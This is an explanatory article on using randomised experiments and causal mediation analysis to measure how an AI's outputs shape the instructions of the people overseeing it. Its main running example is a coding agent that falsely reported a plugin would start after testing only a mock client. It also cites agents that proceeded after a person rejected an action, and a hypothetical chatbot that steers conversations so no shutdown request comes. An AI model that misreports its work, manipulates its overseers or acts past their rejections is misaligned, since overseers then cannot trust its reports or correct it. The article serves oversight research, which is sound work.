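# Using causal mediation analysis to detect AI influence on human instructions

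## The problem and the causal concepts it needs

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for separating the effect of one thing on another into the paths that produce it. Psychologists and clinical researchers use it to study why a treatment works. It is relevant to AI supervision because people who direct AI systems usually read the system's latest output before deciding what to say next. Here, the overseer is the person directing the system, and the instruction is whatever they tell it to do after reading the output, including approval, correction or shutdown. If the output changed the instruction, part of the system's supervision came from the system itself, and experiments can measure how large that part is.

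A real session described in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem on a small scale. A coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) had rebuilt a plugin for a program called OpenCode. The agent tested the plugin with a mock client standing in for OpenCode, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. It then reported that OpenCode should start normally, although the test had never touched OpenCode's actual services. When the user tried again, the program hung. Yang and colleagues wrote a version of the report that the evidence would have supported, which said that the test with the mock client passed and that startup in OpenCode remained to be checked.

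Suppose an overseer sees one of these two reports, either the confident one or the cautious one, and must tell the agent to deploy the plugin to colleagues, revise it, or stop. Both reports describe the same work.

### Why an influenced instruction is a weaker check

Approval works as a check to the extent that the overseer would have withheld it from bad work. Suppose the agent writes the confident report whether or not the plugin works, and the overseer relies only on the report. The overseer will then say "deploy" in either case, so the instruction provides no information about the plugin. Someone who reads the log later may well count the human decision as a second opinion, though it only repeats the agent's. The user in the real session avoided this by restarting the program, which produced evidence the agent had not written.

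Influence is not bad in itself. Reports are meant to inform the overseer, so an accurate report should change what the overseer says. But an instruction based entirely on the report can be no more reliable than the report, so it is not evidence that the report is accurate.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises the worry for an AI system that learns its goal from human feedback while already pursuing it. The feedback then becomes something the system can optimise. In the paper's running example, a child who cannot choose between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, worth 10 against medicine's 1. If the parents agree, the child learns a fact about the world by asking either of them. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses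 the career by choosing whom to ask. A learning process is called "uninfluenceable" if its outcome depends only on the environment, outside the agent's control. The comparison holds even if the coding agent has no strategy for influencing feedback and is not learning at all. Its confident tone may be a habit from training, and the overseer's answer would still depend on how the agent described the matter.

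In interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that many trusted the agent's plan to represent its work faithfully and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. One would skim the agent's closing summary and conclude that "it did the right thing based on what it said". However, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of a sample of 435 work reports. Together, these findings make harmful influence likely, but neither study measured it, because neither compared how the same kind of overseer acts after different reports.

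### From output to result

The causal chain has five parts. The AI's output changes what the overseer believes, the belief shapes the instruction, the instruction changes the AI's later behaviour, and that behaviour produces a result. In the running case, the result is whether the colleagues' program starts or hangs.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a similar chain to analyse shutdown. It runs from an AI system's first decision to the human's request, then to the system's second decision, to whether it shuts down, and finally to how good the outcome is for the human. Their example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could ignore a request to stop, for example by opening a new chat window. It could also steer the conversation so that the request never comes, and a chatbot that did only this would still obey every instruction it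 received. Accounts of corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction, therefore usually rule out manipulating the overseer as well as disobeying.

Each link can fail separately. An instruction need not follow from a belief. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and not preference. Behaviour does not always follow from the instruction either. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents did not carry through 7 of 300 approvals, and that four public workflows on the automation platform n8n went ahead with a protected action after a person had rejected it. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) accordingly requires an overseer who can intervene to have both the understanding to see when action is needed and the causal influence to carry it out.

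An agent can also affect later work without influencing the overseer's instruction. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent resuming a task in a fresh session depends on records of what earlier sessions did. A record that falsely marks work as done can therefore mislead the next agent, whatever the overseer said in between.

### Potential outcomes and randomisation

To say that a report changed an instruction is to compare the instruction given with the one that would have followed a different report. Statisticians express this comparison using potential outcomes. For a given overseer, let Y(1) be the instruction that would follow the confident report and Y(0) the one that would follow the cautious report. The choice of report affected this overseer's instruction if Y(1) and Y(0) differ.

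We can observe an overseer's response to the confident report or to the cautious one, but never both, because an overseer who has read one cannot then read the other as if for the first time. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A single session therefore cannot establish influence, however complete its log, because an overseer who read "should start normally" and typed "deploy" might have deployed anyway.

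Averages over many people are easier to estimate, but not from logs alone. Comparing approval rates after confident and cautious reports in past sessions would not isolate the effect of the reports, because an easy task makes the agent's report more confident and also makes the overseer more willing to approve. Confidence and approval would therefore be correlated even if nobody read the reports. Task difficulty is a confounder here, meaning a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests other possible confounders, since practitioners' oversight varied with risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure. Any of these that is also correlated with how confident the report is will distort the comparison.

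Logs are also most likely to miss the cases where influence was most complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of about 16,000 episodes of misalignment between developer and agent, a share that grew over time. The study counted an episode only if the developer pushed back, which a developer who believed a false report would not do.

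Randomisation prevents confounding. If a coin toss decides which report each overseer reads, then task difficulty, trust and time pressure differ between the two groups only by chance. The version of the output that a participant is randomly assigned is the output condition. Because assignment is random, the condition is independent of Y(1) and Y(0), and the difference between the two groups' deployment rates is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) sets out this reasoning and assumes no interference, meaning that what one overseer does must not depend on which report another overseer saw. Two overseers who compare notes would violate this assumption.

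An average effect of zero can hide effects in individual cases. In a variant of the career example, Armstrong and colleagues make every combination of parental answers equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the choice of parent has no effect on average. Yet in half of the possible families the parents disagree, and the choice determines which answer the child hears. Similarly, a confident report might persuade some overseers and make just as many others suspicious, so that its average effect is zero.

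Experiments on what a reviewer sees are feasible. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, each made 12 decisions to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions. Two of the interfaces organised the same facts differently, which isolates the effect of presentation from that of content. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) is closer to the running case, except that its reviewers were AI models. Across 2,100 pairings of an agent with a software issue, a judge saw either the code change alone, the change with the agent's own final message, or the change with a message the same agent had written about another issue. The third version is a placebo, which separates the effect of the message's content from the effect of having any message. The experiment gave evidence against large average effects on wrongful acceptance, with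 the individual confidence intervals allowing increases of at most about 1 to 3.5 percentage points, but this result may not apply to tired human developers.

Some controlled studies of overseers lack the comparison needed to measure the effect of wording. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The 13.6% catch rate is striking evidence that human review can be weak. But the study did not randomly assign testers to differently worded accounts of the command, so the figure does not measure how much wording affects people's decisions.

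### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Did the AI influence its overseer?" can mean any of the following. The instruction plays a different part in the last of them.

| Question | Cause | Mediator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the output change the instruction? | Output condition | None needed | Instruction |
| By what route did it do so? | Output condition | A belief of the overseer | Instruction |
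| How much of the final result came about because the instruction changed? | Output condition | Instruction | Result |

To find out whether the AI's output changed the human's instruction, a study needs only the total effect, which is the average difference in instructions between output conditions, by whatever route it arises. Researchers can estimate this by randomising the reports and comparing the counts of each instruction between conditions. Mediation analysis at this stage would add unnecessary assumptions.

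Explaining how the report affects the overseer's decision requires a mediator. *Exploring mechanisms of action in clinical trials of complex surgical interventions* describes a mediator as something that "occurs after randomisation and lies on the causal pathway". The overseer's belief that the plugin is safe fits that description, but their years of experience do not, because the report cannot change them. If the confident report leads to more deployments, it may have convinced overseers that the plugin was safe, or it may have made "deploy" feel like the expected reply without changing their opinion. Better evidence in the report would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

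Critics of experiments, as Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) recount in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms*, complain that they give only a "black-box view of causality", an average effect without the process behind it. Randomly assigning the report identifies its effects on the belief and on the instruction, but not the effect of the belief on the instruction. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* traces this gap to the fact that a person's score on the mediator, here the belief, is their own response to the treatment. An overseer in a hurry, for example, may believe more readily and also approve more readily, so belief and approval would be correlated even if the belief had no effect on approval. Researchers could in principle randomise the mediator too, but *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) notes that they often have not, because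 they lacked the foresight, the budget or a feasible way to do it.

For example, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on people working with AI, attributes 32.6% of a treatment's effect on quality in one task to document length, with a 95% interval from 17.7% to 52.8%. The estimate holds only if no unmeasured variable affects both length and quality, an assumption the paper calls strong and possibly false.

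The mediators here are human beliefs and instructions, and the aim is to explain human behaviour. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes how researchers also use causal mediation analysis to study AI models, where the mediator is an activation inside the model and the outcome is the model's output.

In the last question, the instruction is in the middle of the causal chain rather than at the end. Randomising the report still yields its total effect on the result, such as the number of colleagues who end up with a program that hangs, but not the portion that passed through the overseer's instruction. The size of the report's effect on the instruction doesn't determine that portion. The confident report may turn many instructions from "revise" to "deploy" and do no harm because the plugin happened to work, or it may change no instructions and still do damage because the next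 agent reads that startup is fine and skips the test.

A researcher also cannot isolate the effect of the instruction by simply comparing the results that followed "deploy" with those that followed "revise". The overseers who say "revise" may be more experienced, and would also have caught a fault later. If so, their better results would come partly from their experience.

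## Testing whether AI outputs changed the instructions

An experiment can estimate the total effect of a report on the next instruction without measuring what anyone believes. For the plugin, the experiment could run as follows.

1. Each overseer reads a description of the task and writes a first instruction before seeing any of the agent's output.
2. A random number assigns the overseer to the confident report or the cautious one.
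3. The overseer reads the report and writes the next instruction.
4. Coders who do not know which report the overseer read classify that instruction as "deploy", "revise" or "stop".
5. The researcher compares how often each instruction occurs in the two arms (the groups that the random assignment created).

Suppose 62% of overseers say "deploy" after reading the confident report, which steers them towards approval, and 26% do so after reading the cautious report, which is neutral. The estimated total effect on deployment is then 36 percentage points. With 100 overseers in each arm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23 to 49 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference this large.

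The comparison should include everyone who was assigned a report, even people who closed the window without answering, because the report may have driven them away. The comparison measures only the effect of one report relative to the other, so both reports might make overseers less likely to start the program themselves without the 36-point difference showing it.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several ways to randomise such experiments. In a parallel design, like the one above, each participant stays in one condition. In a crossover design, each participant goes through the conditions in a random order. In an interleaved design, each participant completes many tasks, each randomly assigned to a condition. Interleaving produces more instructions per person and allows comparisons within the same person. But an overseer who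 catches a false report on one task may distrust the report on the next, and this carry-over makes it harder to measure the difference between conditions.

### A placebo check

An overseer's first instruction cannot depend on a report they have not yet read, so the first instructions should not differ between the arms except by chance. Economists call this kind of comparison a placebo analysis. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes it as repeating the main analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected and checking whether the estimate is close to zero. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) does this with outcomes from before random assignment, including earnings before an unemployment-insurance experiment. For such an outcome, Y(1) and Y(0) are equal for every individual, not only on average.

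Placebo checks are most valuable when nobody randomised the treatment. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) studied students who chose whether to ask for a tutor. It checked for an "effect" of tutoring on a problem three items before the tutoring. Finding one would have suggested that students who asked for a tutor already differed from those who didn't.

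Fewer things can go wrong in a randomised experiment, but the check can still reveal faulty assignment software, coders who found out which arm an instruction came from, or uneven dropout. For example, if the confident report irritates careful overseers and they leave, the people who remain in that arm will be less careful, and their first instructions will contain fewer requests for tests. A gap in first instructions among those who finished, but not among everyone assigned, would suggest uneven dropout.

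Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small experiment can be too imprecise to detect the gap even when something is wrong. But at the usual 5% significance level, about one sound experiment in twenty will fail by chance.

### Comparing instructions written in free text

Overseers don't usually choose from three buttons. One might write "give it to two people first and keep the old version running", which is neither plain approval nor a request for revision. As Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, point out, nobody can subtract one text from another, so the average difference between two sets of texts has no direct meaning. The researcher first needs a scoring function g that turns each text into a number. The effect on that score is

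θ(g) = E[g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are now the texts that the overseer would write after each report. If g is 1 for an instruction that asks for another test and 0 otherwise, θ(g) is the change in the share of overseers who ask for one.

The simplest approach is to define the scores in advance in a codebook. For the plugin, the scores might show whether the instruction permits deployment, whether it requires a test in OpenCode itself, and whether it limits who receives the plugin. At least two people should apply the codebook independently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measures agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

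Language models can apply a codebook far more cheaply than people can, but their errors may differ between the arms. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight models to rescore student essays from a large randomised trial of a literacy programme. All eight models' scores implied a positive and statistically significant effect, but its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with human scores gave a rather modest estimate. A model can agree well with human scorers overall and still mark one arm too harshly. In the plugin experiment, overseers may borrow phrases from the report they read, and a model might mistake the report's confident wording for the overseer's approval.

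Human labels on a random subset of the data can correct for bias in a model's labels. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal, 2025) describes an estimator that takes the difference between arms in the model's labels and subtracts the difference in the model's bias, which is estimated from the human labels. Suppose a model labels 50% of instructions in the confident arm and 30% in the cautious arm as waiving further tests. People check a random sample from each arm and find that the model overstated the rate by 8 points in the confident arm and 2 points in the cautious arm. The corrected difference is 20 − (8 − 2) = 14 points. If the human labels are right, the estimator is unbiased even when the model's labels are poor, though poor labels make it less precise.

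### Finding differences that nobody expected

A codebook can only capture differences its writer thought of. Modarressi and colleagues therefore start more broadly, by testing whether the arm a text came from can be identified from the text itself. They split the texts randomly into two halves, give a language model the first half with the arms labeled, and have it guess the arm of each text in the second half. If the report had no effect on the instructions, the guesses should be no more accurate than those of a rule that ignores the text.

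To check whether the model's success could be luck, the researcher shuffles the true arm labels of the second half many times and counts how often the same guesses do at least as well against the shuffled labels. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. This test is valid for small samples and requires no assumption about how the language model works, as long as the model never had access to the labels.

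Modarressi and colleagues demonstrated the method on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which a team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. The model classified 86% of the held-out abstracts correctly, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group, and none of 10,000 shuffles did better. The abstracts were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the demonstration shows that the method can find a difference between groups of texts, but not that it has found a causal effect. In a randomised experiment, the same result would be evidence of a causal effect.

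A model that guesses the arm correctly doesn't show us what changed in the instructions, and the change may be trivial. The cautious report mentions a mock client, so overseers who read it may write "mock client" in their instructions. A model could then identify the arm perfectly even if every overseer asked for the same action. Modarressi and colleagues give a similar example, in which people who attended a job-training programme say so.

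The next step is therefore to describe the difference. The language model reads the first half of the texts, each labeled with its arm, and proposes a few themes with a scale for each. Researchers can drop themes that only repeat the treatment, as long as they have not yet seen the second half. Someone who does not know which arm each text came from then scores the second half on the remaining themes. The themes need testing on new texts because a search through many possible differences will find some that exist only by chance in the texts searched.

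Human scoring also matters because a model can misapply a theme. Modarressi and colleagues warn that a model asked which texts are about cars might count texts about boats, so a real difference would be mislabeled. This may have happened in their own results. On a 0-to-3 scale for microeconomic content, human scores averaged 0.55 in the first group of abstracts and 0.89 in the second, while the model's scores averaged 0.55 and 0.38. These differences were in opposite directions, though neither was far beyond sampling error. The clearest difference was in focus on causal inference, where human scores averaged 1.45 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, and the model's scores differed in the same direction.

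The method also measures how much the themes leave out. A simple statistical model using the human scores on five themes guessed the group correctly for 85% of abstracts. This recovered 14 of the 15 percentage points by which the language model, reading the full text, had beaten the simple rule, which Modarressi and colleagues call 93% completeness. Low completeness in the plugin experiment would mean that the reports had changed the instructions in some way the researchers had not yet described.

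Researchers can try many prompts before settling on a set of themes, so the authors recommend that a third party keep the second half of the data until the researchers publicly commit to the themes they will test.

Wibisono and Wang replace the language model's proposals with a direct search. They convert each text into a list of numbers and search a chosen family of scoring functions, with values between 0 and 1, for the one with the largest θ(g). They call this function the maximally contrasting feature, and researchers interpret it by reading texts with high and low scores. The function can also depend on background variables, so a study could find, for example, that a confident report makes novices' instructions shorter and experts' instructions more demanding. Because the search picks the largest effect, its estimated size will tend to be too large in the data used for the search, so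 the effect also needs to be tested on fresh texts.

### An experiment on value priorities

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested whether a conversation with an AI changes what people consider important when they give advice. The researchers randomly assigned 200 US adults to four groups of 50. Three groups talked with an AI (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and the fourth read a fixed AI-written text. Every participant advised people in three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay, and completed a questionnaire about their own values after each one. The AI appeared only in the second dilemma and was prompted to help with the reasoning but never to recommend an action.

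The main outcome was the priority that participants gave to personal goals, such as achievement, over social ones, such as concern for others. Relative to the group that read the fixed text, this priority rose by 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale after participants talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The result did not change after adjusting for scores from the first dilemma, which came before any contact with the AI. By the third dilemma the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

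The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measures the effect of a conversation compared with reading. The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer, so some of the shift may come from the extra time spent thinking. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is still good evidence that conversations with an AI can change people's stated priorities even when the AI doesn't recommend anything. However, the participants were advising other people, not giving instructions to an AI.

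The researchers then looked for signs of the AI's messages in the advice. Two texts about the same dilemma will share words even if neither influenced the other. Rahman and colleagues therefore compared each participant's advice with the messages that participant had received, and with messages the same model had sent another participant about the same dilemma. They calculated what share of the distinct content words in the advice also appeared in each set of messages. The share was higher for the messages the participant had received, by 6.5 percentage points for ChatGPT, 6.8 for Claude and 5.2 for Gemini. The advice was also closer in meaning to those messages, by 0.023 to 0.031 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1.

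This text comparison is weaker causal evidence than the shift in values because participants' own questions shaped the replies. Someone worried about who will care for a disabled sibling may ask the model about care, get a reply on that topic and then write about it. The advice would resemble that person's own conversation more than a stranger's even if the reply had changed nothing. A stronger design would generate two replies to each question, show one at random and compare the participant's next text with both. The participant's earlier concerns would be equally related to both replies on average, so any extra resemblance to the displayed reply would be an effect of reading it.

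Whether an effect is visible also depends on the outcome measured. When Rahman and colleagues placed all the advice from the second dilemma on a two-dimensional map of meaning, the dilemma explained 81% of the variation and the experimental group only 0.6%. With only this map, they would have missed the shift that the questionnaire detected.

### Influence labels in conversation logs

Most conversations with AI systems take place outside experiments, and researchers also want to measure influence there. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a tool for this purpose, and applies it to 638 conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. CoTrace uses language models to extract the requirements that the finished work had to meet, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" for a travel plan, and to find where each one first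 appeared. It then selects earlier turns with similar content. A language model classifies what was said in those turns as contributing directly to the requirement, contributing implicitly by providing context, or unrelated to it.

By this measure, the models accounted for 11–26% of goal shaping, depending on the kind of task. Their share was smallest for overall goals and largest for specific requirements. Users also introduced many requirements after the assistant had said something relevant. In the most common pattern, which covered 60% of a sample of 30 user-created requirements, the assistant supplied a draft or other material and the user then asked for a change or an addition.

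One author checked 184 influence labels against the conversations and judged 95.1% of them correct. To see how much labelling errors could matter, Kim and colleagues also corrupted the judge's output at random. With 30% of the items corrupted, the models' estimated share of goal shaping changed by only 0.7 percentage points.

But these conversations, like any log, do not show what the user would have asked for otherwise. If an overseer reads about the mock client and replies, "Now test it in OpenCode itself", a judge could reasonably label the report as an influence, even if this overseer demands a live test of every plugin. The label identifies a plausible route of influence but does not estimate the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

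CoTrace can also miss influence. If the overseer doesn't ask for a live test because of the confident report, the log contains no such requirement for the judge to label. The causal effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 11–26%. Kim and colleagues describe the scores as analytical estimates, not ground truth about responsibility.

The labels are more informative when they are used as the outcome of an experiment. In 288 simulated sessions, Kim and colleagues compared assistants that had to send a message before using any tool with assistants that could act without one. The assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements when they had to send a message first and 24.5% when they did not. This comparison estimates the effect of a design choice, although language models played the users. Logs labelled by CoTrace could also help researchers decide what to randomise. If requests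 often follow a draft, for example, researchers could test different drafts.

### Effects that cancel out

Opposite effects on different people can average to zero, as in the example of the child choosing a career. If half of the overseers in each arm say "deploy", the confident report may have changed none of their instructions or all of them, and we cannot tell which by recruiting more overseers.

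Researchers can sometimes use background variables, such as expertise, to detect opposite effects that cancel out in the overall average. If a confident AI report persuades novices but makes experts suspicious, comparing results separately for novices and experts will reveal both effects. Researchers need to choose the groups before seeing the results and define them by something measured before the report, since the report could otherwise change who belongs to which group. Opposite effects within a group will still cancel out.

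How much people differ can also change when the average does not. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, average priorities had returned to near the control group's level by the third dilemma. But at that point, participants who had talked with ChatGPT or Gemini differed less from one another than control participants did in how strongly they expressed their priorities. The result for Claude was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

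### How many approvals the report caused

After an incident, someone may want to know whether the report caused a particular approval. That question is about one person, but the experiment gives only averages. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much can be inferred about a single case from averages. They study the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an event would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here, it is the share of approvals given after the confident report that would not have been given after the cautious one.

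Every overseer belongs to one of four types, according to whether they would approve after each report. The two columns of percentages show the most extreme mixtures of types that would produce the earlier approval rates of 62% and 26%.

| What the overseer would do | Fewest approvals caused | Most approvals caused |
|---|---|---|
| Approve after either report | 26% | 0% |
| Approve only after the confident report | 36% | 62% |
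| Approve only after the cautious report | 0% | 26% |
| Approve after neither report | 38% | 12% |

The report therefore caused at least 36% and at most 62% of the overseers assigned to it to approve. This is between 58% (0.36/0.62) and 100% of those who approved. Tian and Pearl prove that such bounds are sharp, meaning that no method can narrow them without further data or assumptions. The bounds would be this wide even if the researcher knew both approval rates exactly, and sampling error in the rates adds to the uncertainty.

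Even at the lower bound, it is more likely than not that the report caused a randomly chosen approval in the confident arm. This holds whenever the approval rate in that arm is more than twice the rate in the other. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used the same threshold to decide legal responsibility.

The range narrows to exactly 58% if we assume that the confident report never puts anyone off, so that nobody approves only after the cautious one. Tian and Pearl call this monotonicity. It is doubtful here, since some experienced developers may well distrust a report that sounds too sure. The experiment cannot settle whether it holds, because randomisation does not reveal how the two potential outcomes are related in the same person, as Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale,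 they propose the milder assumption that the two potential outcomes are positively related. For approvals, this would mean that people who would approve after the cautious report are at least as likely as others to approve after the confident one. At least 62% of the 26% who would approve after the cautious report would then also approve after the confident one, and the upper bound would fall from 100% to 74%.

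Background information can narrow the bounds without any such assumption. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) describes a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which researchers calculated the bounds separately for groups of similar patients and averaged them. The upper bound on the share of patients for whom the treatment made the difference fell from 23.7% to 16.8%, while the lower bound stayed at zero.

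In the plugin experiment, the groups could be based on the overseers' first instructions. Suppose half of the overseers initially asked for a quick release, and 90% of them approve after the confident report and 50% after the cautious one. Among the other half, who initially asked for thorough testing, the rates are 34% and 2%. The overall rates are still 62% and 26%, but we can now say that the report caused between 58% and 68% of the approvals in the confident arm. The probability that the report caused a given approval in that arm also depends heavily on the overseer's first instruction, ranging from 44% to 56% if the overseer wanted a quick release and reaching at least 94% if the overseer asked for thorough testing.

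## Direct and indirect effects, with a worked example

Mediation analysis divides the 36-point rise in approvals into an indirect effect, which runs through the overseer's belief that the plugin is safe, and a direct effect, which is the rest. Statisticians have several definitions of these effects, which can give different answers on the same data.

Three variables describe the example:

- A is the output condition. A = 1 is the confident report, from here on the steering report, and A = 0 is the cautious one, the neutral report. Both give the same facts.
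- M is the mediator. M = 1 if the overseer believes, after reading the report, that the change is safe, and M = 0 if not.
- Y is the instruction. Y = 1 if the overseer tells the agent to deploy without review, which counts as approval, and Y = 0 for any other instruction.

After the neutral report, 40% of overseers believe the change is safe. After the steering report, 70% do. Approval depends on both the report and the belief:

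| Approval rate | Does not believe it is safe (M = 0) | Believes it is safe (M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral report (A = 0) | 10% | 50% |
| Steering report (A = 1) | 20% | 80% |

These are invented figures, and the effects below have a causal meaning only under the assumptions in the next section.

The overall approval rate for each report is the average of the two rates in its row, weighted by the share of overseers who hold each belief. It is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.26 after the neutral report and 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.62 after the steering report. The total effect is therefore 0.36, as before.

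### Giving everyone the same belief

Let Y(a, m) be the instruction that an overseer would give after report a while holding belief m. The controlled direct effect is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)].

The controlled direct effect (CDE) compares the two reports when everyone holds the same belief. If nobody believed the change was safe, the steering report would raise approvals from 10% to 20%, so CDE(0) is 0.10. If everybody believed it, approvals would rise from 50% to 80%, so CDE(1) is 0.30.

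Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect gives the part of the total that would disappear if someone brought all overseers to the same belief, for instance by showing them a convincing test in OpenCode itself. A test that convinced everyone the plugin was unsafe would remove 26 of the 36 points, and one that convinced everyone it was safe would remove 6. Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that a trial can estimate this kind of quantity by randomising both the treatment and an intervention that controls the mediator.

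The amount removed is useful for choosing a policy, but it is not an indirect effect. It can differ from zero even when the treatment never changes the mediator, as *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) points out. Suppose 40% of overseers believed the change was safe after either report. Approvals would then rise from 26% to 44%, a total effect of 0.18. Subtracting CDE(0) leaves 0.08, although none of the effect comes from a change in belief.

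### Letting each person keep their own belief

The natural effects use the belief that each overseer would actually have. Let M(0) be an overseer's belief after the neutral report and M(1) the same overseer's belief after the steering report. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl defines

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of replacing the neutral report with the steering one while each overseer keeps the belief they would have had after the neutral report. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of changing each overseer's belief to what it would have been after the steering report while the report stays neutral.

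Pearl takes the idea of a direct effect partly from a US court ruling on employment discrimination. The court's test was whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". For the plugin, the question is whether an overseer would have given the same instruction if they had read a steering report but their belief about safety had been the same.

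Natural and controlled direct effects can differ even for one person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. This patient takes no aspirin when untreated, so the drug has no natural direct effect on them. Its controlled direct effect is not zero, because the drug would work if someone made sure the patient took aspirin. Similarly, the steering might sway an overseer only once they believe the plugin is safe, and they might believe that only after the steering report.

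The indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding the belief constant blocks the route through the belief, but the example has no variable we could hold constant to block the direct route.

Natural effects are difficult to measure because they depend on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for an overseer who read the steering report but held the belief that the neutral report would have given them. This quantity is called cross-world because it combines one output condition with the mediator value from the other. Researchers can run a trial to observe what overseers do after each report, but they can't observe this combination. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

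### The mediation formula

With the right assumptions, researchers can calculate the average of Y(1, M(0)) from ordinary data. The derivation has three steps.

1. Split the overseers by the belief they would have after the neutral report. The probability of approval is then the sum, over both beliefs m, of the probability that M(0) = m and Y(1, m) = 1. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove a general theorem that permits this step, which needs no assumption about confounding.
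2. Assume that the belief an overseer would have after the neutral report tells us nothing about what they would do after the steering report at a given belief. Each joint probability then becomes a product, P(Y(1, m) = 1) × P(M(0) = m).
3. Assume that there is no confounding, so that observed rates can stand in for both factors.

The result for the example is 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.44. It combines the approval rates from the steering arm with the beliefs from the neutral arm. The same reasoning gives Pearl's general expressions, now known as the mediation formula:

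NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | A = 1, M = m) − E(Y | A = 0, M = m)] × P(M = m | A = 0)

NIE = Σₘ E(Y | A = 0, M = m) × [P(M = m | A = 1) − P(M = m | A = 0)].

The natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each belief is after the neutral report, which gives 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.18. To get the natural indirect effect, researchers multiply the change in how common each belief is by the approval rate for that belief in the neutral arm, then add the results. This gives 0.10 × (0.3 − 0.6) + 0.50 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.12. If background variables such as experience affect both belief and approval, researchers apply these formulas within each group of similar overseers and average the results.

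### Two ways to divide the same effect

The two natural effects add up to 0.30, which is 0.06 less than the total effect of 0.36, because both start from the neutral report. To divide the full 0.36 into direct and indirect effects, we must change the report and the belief one after the other, and the division depends on which changes first.

| Order of change | Approval rate at each stage | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Share through belief |
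|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report first, then belief | 0.26 → 0.44 → 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 50% |
| Belief first, then report | 0.26 → 0.38 → 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 33% |

The 0.38 is the approval rate for overseers who read the neutral report but hold the beliefs the steering report would have given them: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.50.

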